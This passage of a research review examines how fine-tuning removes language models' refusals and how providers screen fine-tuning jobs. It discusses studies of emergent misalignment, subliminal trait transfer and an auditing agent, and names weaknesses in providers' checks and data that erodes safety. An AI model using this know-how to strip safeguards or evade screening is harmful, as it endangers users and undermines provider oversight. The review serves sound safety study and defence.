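To test this, the researchers measured which words each layer favoured for the start of the model's answer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended up higher. They also copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. A high figure is expected here, because those activations almost determine the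 next word, so copying them is nearly the same as copying the answer.

Guo and colleagues also found that refusals are easy to bring back. Training on ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to zero after the 100-example job, and 50 safety examples were enough after a job with 5,000. Starting the answer with an apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.12% in a model given extra safety training before the Alpaca examples. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning left the model's knowledge of harm intact. The apology is weak evidence for that, because the 2024 experiments got much the same result from base models with no safety training. The ten examples are better evidence, since it would be hard to teach a model to recognise every kind of harm with so few.

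The training also damaged the model too much for customers to want to keep it. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 examples, and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guessing would score about 25%.

With LoRA, the less compute-intensive method that Microsoft's service uses, training on 100 examples left the exam score almost unchanged, and only 2.4% of the model's answers were unsafe. Training on 5,000 examples raised that share to 44.8%, while the exam score was still 65.3%. The second result is more worrying for customers of a fine-tuning service, because the model would seem to work well and they would have little reason to check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

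### New training over old

The 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues suggested a more general cause, catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what the model learned from an old one that no longer appears in the data. The model would then lose its refusals for the same reason that a model trained further only on French might lose some of its German. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the problem as forgetting, and reports that training on mathematics, code or film-review data made Llama-2 and Mistral models easier to attack.

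Forgetting does not explain why refusals should go before other abilities. A model has billions of weights, and if only a few directions of change affect its refusals, training on pharmacy questions ought to miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, put this intuition into numbers. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss of safety is roughly

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F \, \Delta\theta$$

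F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's safe answers are to a change in its weights in each direction. Springer and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of this sensitivity. If ten directions out of a billion mattered, only about a hundred-millionth of a random change's squared length would fall in them, and the model would keep its refusals.

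But training follows the slope of the customer's objective rather than moving at random, and this slope changes direction as the weights change. Springer and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the path bends towards the sensitive directions even if it starts at right angles to them. The distance the weights move along those directions grows with the square of the training time t. The loss of safety grows with the square of that distance, so it grows as t⁴. Doubling the length of a short training run would then multiply the loss of safety by 16, which would look like a sudden collapse to anyone who tested the model only occasionally.

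The proof depends on the customer's objective curving towards the sensitive directions. The researchers did not measure whether it does, because the calculation takes too much computation for large models. They did check that only a few directions are sensitive, and that harmful training runs moved the weights further along them. So the theory describes how harmless training could weaken refusals, but it doesn't establish that this happened to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

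These explanations can all be true at once. New training can remove a model's refusals by shifting a few sensitive weights, and the effect can show up mainly in the first words of its answers. Guo and colleagues suggest that small fine-tuning jobs mainly stop the model from acting on a refusal signal it still has, while large ones make it forget more broadly, including how to refuse.

### Which harmless data does the damage

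If researchers could tell in advance which harmless datasets are risky, customers could avoid them. Researchers have found some patterns in the data. Reviewing earlier work, Fraser and colleagues report that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most harm. *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026) adds failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic told as a story, and direct coding tasks. These types of data have little in common except that they all seem harmless. Other research, summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), points to the similarity between a customer's data and the data used for safety training.

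*DataShield* (2026) scores each training example by how far it shifts the model's activations towards compliance. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples severely damaged the models' safety, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones left them safer than before.

Springer and colleagues instead measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights in safety-sensitive directions. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on seven datasets, and a judge model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for Qwen3-1.7B after training that adjusted every weight:

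| Training data | Average harmfulness rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1.24 |
| Conversation summaries | 2.15 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 |
| 100 random school mathematics problems | 3.42 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data | 3.68 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 |

Fine-tuning this small model on a hundred mathematics problems damaged its safety training over three-quarters as much as fine-tuning it on openly harmful data. The researchers' measure separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones, but it failed to identify the chosen Alpaca examples as dangerous and did not work reliably with LoRA.

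Guo and colleagues are more doubtful that choosing the right examples can solve the problem. Using a method from earlier work, they selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with safety. The rate of unsafe answers still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. With a second method, one of the three models they tried did worse on the selected examples than on random ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the result in *DataShield*, though the scoring methods differ and the training settings may too. For now, no score is dependable enough for customers to rely on instead of testing the finished model.

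### Emergent misalignment

All the models so far became more willing to do what a user asks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, early 2025), GPT-4o instead began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to its fine-tuning data. It had been fine-tuned through OpenAI's API on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user had not asked for and was not told about. On a chosen set of open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave essentially none.

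This effect did not appear in two controls, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough. It also mattered that the assistant in the examples was harming someone who trusted it. The model still refused most openly harmful requests, unlike a model that had simply lost its refusals.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it by training GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They used a stricter standard than Betley's, counting an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on wrong advice in any one of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training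 on correct advice did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a question about making money quickly with suggestions that included robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

The researchers ran the same tests on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and bad advice made it misaligned to about the same degree. Emergent misalignment therefore cannot just be safety training wearing off. It also appeared under reinforcement learning, when a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. The researchers ran this experiment inside OpenAI and measured malice, not lost refusals, but it shows that a grader alone can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task, even with no bad answers in the training file.

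Wang and colleagues explain the effect by personas, patterns of character that a model learns from its initial training text. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's activations down into features people can often interpret. The comparison highlighted a feature that, in ordinary text, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, which they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. On this account, training on bad advice reinforces whatever makes bad advice more likely, including playing a malicious character, who would behave badly in other ways too.

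A year later, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The explanation is persuasive because changing the features changes the behaviour, but it is still incomplete. In GPT-4o, different kinds of bad data led to different mixtures of misbehaviour, and no single feature accounted for any of them.

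Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to bring the insecure-code model's misalignment score down to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice brought it down to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original level.

An honest customer would usually have a mixture of good and bad data. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code they saw it only when three-quarters of the data was bad. At 5% bad data, they detected no misalignment, but the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active. They also report that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent after only five to ten training steps on harmless text written by people.

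### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues described an even less visible effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write long lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. Misalignment passed to the student in the same way, and traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning.

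The transfer worked only when teacher and student started from the same base model. The numbers carry small traces of the teacher's weights, which push a student with nearly identical weights in the same direction. The signal therefore isn't a message that any reader could find with enough effort.

The danger is limited because both models must share a base model, but many customers meet that condition. People often train one model on another's answers. A company that trains GPT-4.1 on text from an earlier fine-tuned GPT-4.1 meets the condition, and so does a hobbyist working with two models derived from the same Llama model.

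### Attackers and honest customers

These findings cover both deliberate misuse and accidental loss of safety training. A customer who wants a model without refusals chooses data for that purpose and will try again if the first attempt fails, while a customer who wants a better chatbot doesn't know that anything else has changed. The same training can cause both problems, and Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that attackers might look for harmless data that does unusual damage. Misuse endangers the attacker's chosen targets, whereas an accident endangers the customer's own users. Qi and colleagues imagine a school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor, trusts its original safety training, and ends up with a chatbot that gives harmful answers to teenagers.

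Checks on training data mainly help against openly harmful files. They do little for the school, because its file contains nothing objectionable. Keeping the weights private doesn't help the school either, because by default a hosted job uses the same training objective as a job on downloaded weights.

Honest customers, unlike attackers, want the problem found. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, argue that whoever fine-tuned the model is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage, because it exists only in their version. With downloaded weights, they can test the model's answers, inspect its activations and edit its weights directly. A customer of a closed service can test the answers and pay for another round of training, but only the provider can look inside the model.

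## How do providers screen training data and fine-tuned models?

Providers can check a fine-tuning job when a customer opens an account, when the training file arrives, when the trained model is ready, and while people are using it. OpenAI and Microsoft describe checks on the data and the finished model. Google and Amazon have published much less about how they check fine-tuned models.

### Opening an account

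To fine-tune a model, most customers mainly need a way to pay. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) offered the service to every developer on a paid plan, though the company has since closed it to new customers. Microsoft requires a subscription to Azure, its cloud service, and a user role that the customer's own organisation can assign. Fine-tuning Gemini requires a Google Cloud project with billing switched on, according to HexDocs' *Model Fine-Tuning Guide*, a third-party manual. Amazon's Bedrock service hosts models from several developers, and customers must request access to a model before they train it, according to Amazon Web Services' *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?* None of these documents mentions having to tell the provider what the new model is for.

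Providers have been more selective about customers during trial periods. Microsoft let a group of early adopters fine-tune GPT-4 for six months before opening the service to other customers in May 2024. When Claude 3 Haiku became available for fine-tuning on Bedrock that July, customers had to apply through their AWS account team or a support ticket, according to Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). General release followed in November.

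An account at least gives the provider someone to warn or suspend. In its *Safety best practices*, OpenAI advises customers who build their own products to make users log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further.

### Checking the training file

OpenAI has screened training files since it launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. DailyAI's *Simply fine-tuning LLMs can remove alignment guardrails* (2023) quotes the company's description of the process. Files went through the Moderation API, a free public tool that sorts text into categories of harm, and then through a second system that used GPT-4. ITPro's *Fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo opens door for company-specific models, GPT-4 level performance* reports that OpenAI kept the data for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Qi and colleagues' ten harmful examples did not trigger these checks.

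When OpenAI rejects a file, it now tells the customer that either too many examples violate its usage policies or the file "attempts to create model outputs that violate" them. The first reason implies that OpenAI tolerates some bad examples, but the message doesn't specify whether "too many" means a number or a share of the file. The difference matters because Souly and colleagues found that the damage depends on the number. The second reason concerns what the file would teach the model, so a file might fail even if no single line looks harmful.

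Microsoft sets a severity limit for four kinds of content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If a file exceeds the limit, Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge them, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. The categories cover abusive or disturbing text but not fraud or malware.

Google Cloud's guide to tuning Gemini sets limits on training files, such as 10 million text-only examples for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but describes no check on their content. The AWS list of reasons why Bedrock jobs fail covers permissions, regions, file formats and image sizes, but not harmful content. Providers may still run checks they don't document. For example, Murphy and colleagues had to get past a data check on Bedrock when they fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku.

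### Testing the finished model

Because harmless data can also weaken refusals, a clean training file doesn't guarantee a safe model. OpenAI therefore tests each finished model in 13 categories, which it lists in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*:

- **Hate and harassment:** hateful content, hateful content with threats of violence, and threatening harassment.
- **Sexual content:** sexual content in general, and sexual content involving anyone under 18.
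- **Violence:** depictions of death, violence or injury.
- **Self-harm:** encouragement or instructions, and statements by a speaker who intends to self-harm.
- **Illicit acts:** advice or instructions for committing them.
- **Propaganda:** praise or assistance for ideologies that OpenAI's policies forbid.
- **Other policy violations:** three categories called "advice", "sensitive" and "highly-sensitive", which OpenAI defines only as advice or data that violates its policies.

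Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many tested examples fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. Part of the test appears as "refusals_v3" in error messages that customers have posted online, so that part probably measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

OpenAI's fine-tuning test has 13 categories, but none specifically for biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The closest is illicit acts, for which OpenAI's example is "how to shoplift". The Moderation API also has 13 categories, nine of which are the same as the test's. One of the four that the test lacks covers illicit advice that involves violence or obtaining a weapon.

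OpenAI may well ask about weapons and hacking under "illicit" or "advice", but those questions would share a threshold with much less serious ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the illicit category had 100 questions, five of them about biological weapons, and OpenAI blocked any model that failed more than ten. A model that answered all five weapons questions and refused the other 95 would pass. Any single threshold for mild and severe harms has this weakness unless the severe ones count for more.

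Microsoft introduced its model test in May 2024, along with the data check described above. The company said in a blog post that it added them because customers worried that fine-tuning would accidentally remove a model's safeguards, and because it wanted to stop people from removing them on purpose (AliciaFrame, *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*, 2024).

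Microsoft's software holds simulated conversations with the trained model and checks for the same four kinds of harm as in the training data. Microsoft says it tests its base models the same way, with Azure's standard safety metrics. In the general safety evaluation Microsoft offers customers, one copy of GPT-4o attacks the application being tested and a second rates the severity of each answer from very low to high. Microsoft then calculates a defect rate, the percentage of answers with undesired content. The fine-tuning test probably works similarly, since Microsoft blocks a model that produces harmful content "at above an acceptable rate".

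Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if Microsoft has let them loosen the content filters on their other models. The service records only whether the model is "deployable" or "not deployable". When it blocks a job, it tells the customer which categories failed and does not charge for the job.

This account of Microsoft's test dates from when GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 were its most advanced models for fine-tuning. Microsoft has kept the test since then, and the index *Agent-Skills microsoft-foundry-classic* still listed a documentation page on it in April 2026. Microsoft says customers who pause a job can use the partly trained model only after a safety evaluation. A more recent Microsoft troubleshooting table lists training data full of personal information as a cause of safety blocks at deployment. The original four categories did not include personal information, so the company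 may have widened its checks.

Google Cloud offers automatic evaluation of tuned Gemini models, but presents it as a way to measure task performance. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI* recommends that customers do their own safety testing. When Anthropic announced fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, it said its technique preserved the model family's "low risk of harmful outputs", but gave no figure and described no test. Murphy and colleagues later fine-tuned the same model until it rarely refused harmful requests.

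### Watching the model in use

A provider can keep checking a fine-tuned model after releasing it to the customer, because every request still passes through the provider's computers. In its 2024 announcement for GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to continuously run automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and to monitor their use. A June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Safety checks* also mentions safety checks on "all fine-tuned models".

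OpenAI monitors GPT-5 and later models with software that sorts requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access. OpenAI can also hold back an answer while it runs further checks, or block one end user without blocking the whole organisation. When monitoring individual users, it currently concentrates on suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

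This might make up for the lack of a biological weapons category in the earlier test. However, the models OpenAI lists for supervised fine-tuning are all versions of GPT-4.1, which is older than GPT-5, and OpenAI does not state that it applies the same risk classifiers to them. But the warning Fraser and colleagues received about political campaign material shows that OpenAI was monitoring the account they used for fine-tuning.

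Microsoft filters both prompts and answers for the four kinds of harm. By default, the filters block content of medium severity or above, but customers can adjust them. Microsoft also runs abuse detection on the OpenAI models it hosts.

Amazon's monitoring depends on the model and the service. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon reserves the right to use automated detection, ask customers about suspicious activity, and suspend those who break the rules or don't reply. Customers can also build their own versions of Amazon's Nova models through a programme called Nova Forge and run them on SageMaker, another Amazon service. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes classifiers that may check both requests and answers. Microsoft waives the charge for training a model that fails its test, but Amazon may bill a customer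 when automated tests find that a Nova Forge model's answers break Amazon's rules.

The table summarises what the four companies describe. An empty space in their documentation does not prove that they run no check.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google (Gemini) | Amazon (Bedrock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Existing customers only since May 2026; previously any developer on a paid plan | Azure subscription and a user role | Google Cloud project with billing | AWS account and access to the base model |
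| Training data | Rejects files with too many violations or a forbidden purpose | Four harm categories, with a set severity limit | No content check described | No content check described, though researchers met one in 2025 |
| Finished model | 13 categories, each with a pass threshold | Simulated conversations covering four harm categories | Quality evaluation; customers advised to test safety | No safety test described |
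| Use | Automated tests and monitoring | Adjustable filters and abuse detection | Safety filters available; customers advised to monitor | Automated abuse detection; possible suspension |

### What honest customers report

Customers who believe their data is harmless have complained on OpenAI's and Microsoft's forums about blocked fine-tuning jobs. These posts come from people with a grievance, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the files. The posts describe the kinds of errors customers believe they have encountered, but they cannot be used to estimate how common those errors are.

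Customers most often complain that OpenAI rejects files that its public moderation tool has passed. In the thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, one customer had checked every line of a dataset and found almost nothing flagged. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, another removed every example flagged in any category, which left 6% of the data, and OpenAI still rejected the file. A third, in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, got a dataset accepted only after cutting it from 120 lines to 15.

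Passing the Moderation API did not guarantee that OpenAI would accept a training file. In 2023, the API was one of two systems OpenAI used to screen these files, and it judges a piece of text without considering what the whole file would teach a model. But when an academic who studied political speech asked for help, OpenAI's support staff recommended the Moderation API, as the researcher reported in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*. The researcher was training GPT-4o mini to classify political statements, some of them crude, and had already run the same task on GPT-3.5. A public benchmark of political tweets also failed OpenAI's screening. In the same discussion, another customer reported that OpenAI had accepted examples that the Moderation API flagged.

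Whether a file passes screening also depends on the model being fine-tuned. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that OpenAI accepted a file for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for every GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model. OpenAI may have been applying stricter rules to its more capable models, which would be sensible, but the error message included no explanation of the difference.

Microsoft's customers have had similar problems. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes a dataset that Microsoft rejected for violence even though Cohen had cleaned it with OpenAI's moderation tool. The data included dialogue from films and television. Microsoft did not identify the offending lines, so Cohen had no obvious way to repair the file.

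Removing the flagged data is not always an option. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (February 2025), Ayala asked Microsoft for help with a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, because the data check had flagged examples for violence that the classifier needed. Ayala's organisation already had permission to change Microsoft's content filters, but that permission did not cover training data. A model meant to recognise threats needs examples of threats in its training data. Anthropic advertised this use for Claude 3 Haiku, reporting that fine-tuning raised its accuracy at moderating online comments, including threats and explicit content, from 81.5% to 99.6%.

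Data screening can also hinder honest customers who try to keep their model safe. They can add training examples that pair harmful requests with refusals, which would help the model pass the later test. But a customer in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* warned that the initial scan may reject a file for containing such examples.

The safety test of the finished model can also give different results for the same data. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that GPT-4.1 mini failed the test after being fine-tuned on a dataset that had passed before, with the same settings and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). A reply announced that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again, which suggests a fault or a change on OpenAI's side. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation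 Error*, several customers' fine-tuning jobs failed because the safety test itself stopped with an error. One customer asked for a release note explaining the fix and did not get one.

Chance can also change a result, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Fraser and colleagues examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models partly to see whether safety scores repeat, and concluded that fine-tuning disrupts their consistency. A simple calculation shows why this matters near a threshold. Suppose a test asks 100 questions and blocks a model that gives more than ten harmful answers. If the model has a 10% chance of answering each question harmfully, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance of being blocked is

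$$P(X > 10) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{100-k} \approx 0.42$$

Here X is the number of harmful answers. The same model would fail about four tests in ten. If each answer had a 5% chance of being harmful, the model would fail only about one test in a hundred, and with a 15% chance it would fail nine in ten. A provider could reduce the effect of luck by asking more questions or by repeating any test with a close result.

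### Inspection and privacy

A provider has to inspect a customer's file to find harmful examples, and the file may hold some of the customer's most confidential text. If the hospital pharmacy from the first section used real questions from patients, its file might include messages about overdoses, which software could mistake for encouragement of self-harm. A human reviewer would probably see the difference, but would have to read the patients' messages to do so.

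Providers have tried to limit this intrusion by leaving most of the inspection to software and keeping little of the data. Microsoft promises to protect what customers send to its models in the same way as their documents and email. It runs its fine-tuning tests in a private workspace for each customer, in the same region as the customer's service, and does not store training data for them. This protects the pharmacy's patients, but it also limits what Microsoft can learn later. Microsoft could infer from a series of "not deployable" results that a customer keeps trying to train a harmful model, but it could not tell from the results alone what the customer wanted the model to do. It also could not use these records to find out why it approved a model that later caused harm.

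Amazon's rules for storing and reviewing customers' traffic vary by model. For Nova Forge models on SageMaker, it stores neither requests nor answers, and no person reviews them. But for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of Anthropic's recent models, AWS keeps all traffic on Bedrock for up to 30 days and may have people review whatever its classifiers flag. Some eligible business customers are exempt from this storage until the end of 2026, after which AWS plans to let customers in the same programme hold the encryption keys and supply the storage themselves. These rules cover ordinary use of the models, not fine-tuning files, but they show that a provider can demand more access when it considers a model more dangerous.

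Automatic inspection is better for privacy than human review, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. The academic with the political dataset asked OpenAI for an exception and had heard nothing a month later. Reviewing such requests would cost money, and the customer would have to let someone read the data. Many honest customers might agree to that if they would otherwise lose the project.

### What providers do not publish

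Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft publishes the thresholds for its checks or the questions it uses to test fine-tuned models. They also don't publish error rates, including the false positive rate, or the number of jobs they block. Google and Amazon don't publish such figures either.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If customers knew the test questions, they could train a model to refuse those and answer everything else. An attacker who knew the exact thresholds would know how much harmful data to include. Even identifying the rejected lines, which honest customers have repeatedly asked for, would let an attacker learn from each failed attempt.

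Providers have less reason to keep error rates secret, and OpenAI already publishes accuracy figures for its public moderation tool. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a score for each category that combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the tool flags. A perfect score is 1. The tool scores 0.950 for sexual content, but only 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. These scores come from OpenAI's own test data and cover only the moderation tool, not the screening of fine-tuning jobs. Similar figures for the fine-tuning checks would help customers judge how far to rely on them. Knowing how many jobs a provider blocks each year, and how many of those decisions it later reverses, would be of little use to an attacker.

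## How much harmful fine-tuning does screening catch?

Without published error rates, evidence on how much the providers' checks catch has to come from outside researchers. The earliest figures are from October 2023, when Qi and colleagues ran the 100 openly harmful examples from their main experiment through several automatic tools. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 requests and 21 of the 100 answers. Of two other tools, which score text for toxicity, Perspective flagged 4 requests and 17 answers, and Detoxify flagged 6 requests and 27 answers.

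The check on OpenAI's fine-tuning service flagged none of the 100 examples. GPT-4, which the researchers used as their judge, gave all 100 the worst possible score.

### Strictness and ability

The fine-tuning check that flagged nothing and the judge that flagged everything probably differed mainly in their instructions and in how bad an example had to be before it counted, rather than in ability. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* confirms that part of the fine-tuning check also used GPT-4. Qi and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had made its check much more reluctant to flag data. By December 2023, OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4 was rejecting small files of openly harmful examples, which suggests that OpenAI could have done so earlier.

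The moderation tool had a different problem in 2023, when it had no category for illicit advice. A forum post, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, notes that only the newer version of the tool returns this category, and OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) dates that version to September 2024. In OpenAI's tests, even the newer version scored only 0.725 out of 1 for illicit advice that involves violence or weapons, and 0.637 for threatening harassment, its lowest score.

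Even a weak tool can stop a lot of harmful files if the provider is strict enough. Suppose a provider rejected any file in which the tool flagged a single answer. If the tool catches each harmful answer with probability 0.21, independently of the others, it would stop a file of ten harmful examples with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.21)^{10} \approx 0.91$$

The same rule could also block honest customers. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini report that OpenAI's newer tool flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, a public dataset of ordinary requests and answers. One of the flagged examples contained a passage reflecting on death. At that rate, a harmless file of ten examples would fail about 68% of the time, and a harmless file of 100 would almost never pass. Qi and colleagues' judge might have done better, but they did not report how many harmless training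 examples it would have flagged, so a provider can't tell from its perfect score how often it would block honest customers.

### From single examples to whole jobs

Since 2023, several studies have trained unsafe models on data in which each example, read alone, looked harmless.

Making a line-by-line check stricter cannot solve this. Such a check scores every example and rejects the file if too many scores are high. If each line of a harmful file could just as well appear in an honest customer's file, any threshold that rejects the harmful file will reject many honest ones too. One harmful file in Egler, Schulman and Carlini's study consisted almost entirely of HelpSteer examples, and every line that the moderation tool flagged was harmless.

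Reading the whole file is better, but it is still hard to predict what the training will do. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether machine-learning researchers could tell which behaviour each of 64 datasets would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading AI model was right in 86%, although larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. The datasets varied in how surprising their effects were, and an ordinary customer's file may be easier to judge. Still, a provider shouldn't assume that a careful human reader would notice what its software had missed.

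The same file may be dangerous for one model and harmless for another, as the experiments on subliminal learning showed. A provider therefore has to judge the data together with the model before and after training.

### An auditor that questions the model

Egler, Schulman and Carlini built an AI agent to screen fine-tuning jobs. It is Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, with instructions and tools for the task. It can read lines from the training file, ask other models to summarise the whole file, and put the same question to the original model and the fine-tuned one. It can also run code and use Qi and colleagues' benchmark of 330 harmful requests. The agent chooses which tools to use and in what order, then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

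The benchmark has a standard form, which sends the requests unchanged, and an adapted form, in which the auditor first changes the system prompt or the wording of the requests to match what it has found in the training file. The adapted form matters because some of the harmful models behaved well in ordinary tests and misbehaved only in the circumstances they had been trained for.

The researchers tested the auditor on eight harmful fine-tunes from earlier studies, including one that causes emergent misalignment, and on five harmless ones. They made all 13 by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and all passed the checks in place at the time. The training data for the harmless five included Alpaca, HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, and text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data. With each set of tools, the auditor examined every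 model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones.

A provider has to choose the score at which it blocks a job. A lower threshold blocks more harmful jobs but also more harmless ones. The table shows how often the auditor caught harmful jobs at thresholds that allowed false positive rates of 0%, 1% and 5%.

| What the auditor could use | 0% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
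| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate, and it caught each of the eight harmful models at least some of the time. Reading the data alone caught 23.1%, and a standard benchmark alone caught 19.4%. Of these methods, the benchmark is the closest to the tests that OpenAI and Microsoft describe for finished models. Knowing what is in the file helps mainly because the auditor then knows what to ask the model.

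The 56.2% detection rate is fragile because it depends heavily on the scores of one or two harmless audits. With 100 harmless audits, a false positive rate of 1% means one wrong flag. If the researchers had raised the threshold enough to avoid that flag, the auditor would have caught about 10 of the 160 harmful audits instead of about 90. Removing only the auditor's ability to run code cut the detection rate at 1% false positives from 56.2% to 4.2% but hardly changed the rate at 5%. This is most likely because one or two more harmless audits happened to score very high.

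Even if the 100 trials had been independent, one wrong flag would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 5%. They were not independent, because they covered only five models, and the researchers picked the threshold using the same audits. Five harmless jobs also cannot represent everything businesses want from fine-tuning.

Some of the flags counted as wrong were arguably right. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its replies were neither helpful nor very coherent, and training on Alpaca can also weaken refusals. Egler, Schulman and Carlini counted these models as harmless because nobody intended harm. An honest customer would still want to know about the weakened refusals, so a provider might do better to report separately whether the model is safe and whether the customer seems to be attacking it. Other flags were clearly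 mistakes, such as the high scores the auditor gave the model trained on proteins and disease because it mistook the data for false medical information.

With only data and questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate, while Claude Sonnet 4 caught 20.3%. Both auditors are now old models. A current one would probably do better, but attackers can use current models too. The researchers tried and failed to mislead their auditor, but they expected that a more skilled attacker might succeed.

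### When harmful jobs are rare

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but its effect depends on how many jobs are malicious in the first place. No provider publishes that number. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious, and that the auditor performs as it did in the study. It catches 5.6 of the 10, and it wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, which is about 100. The chance that a flagged job really is malicious follows from Bayes' rule:

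$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.562}{0.001 \times 0.562 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.053$$

Here π is the share of jobs that are malicious, t is the share of malicious jobs the auditor catches, and f is the false positive rate. Only about one flagged job in 20 is malicious. If f were actually 5%, the auditor would wrongly flag about 500 jobs, and one flagged job in 90 would be malicious.

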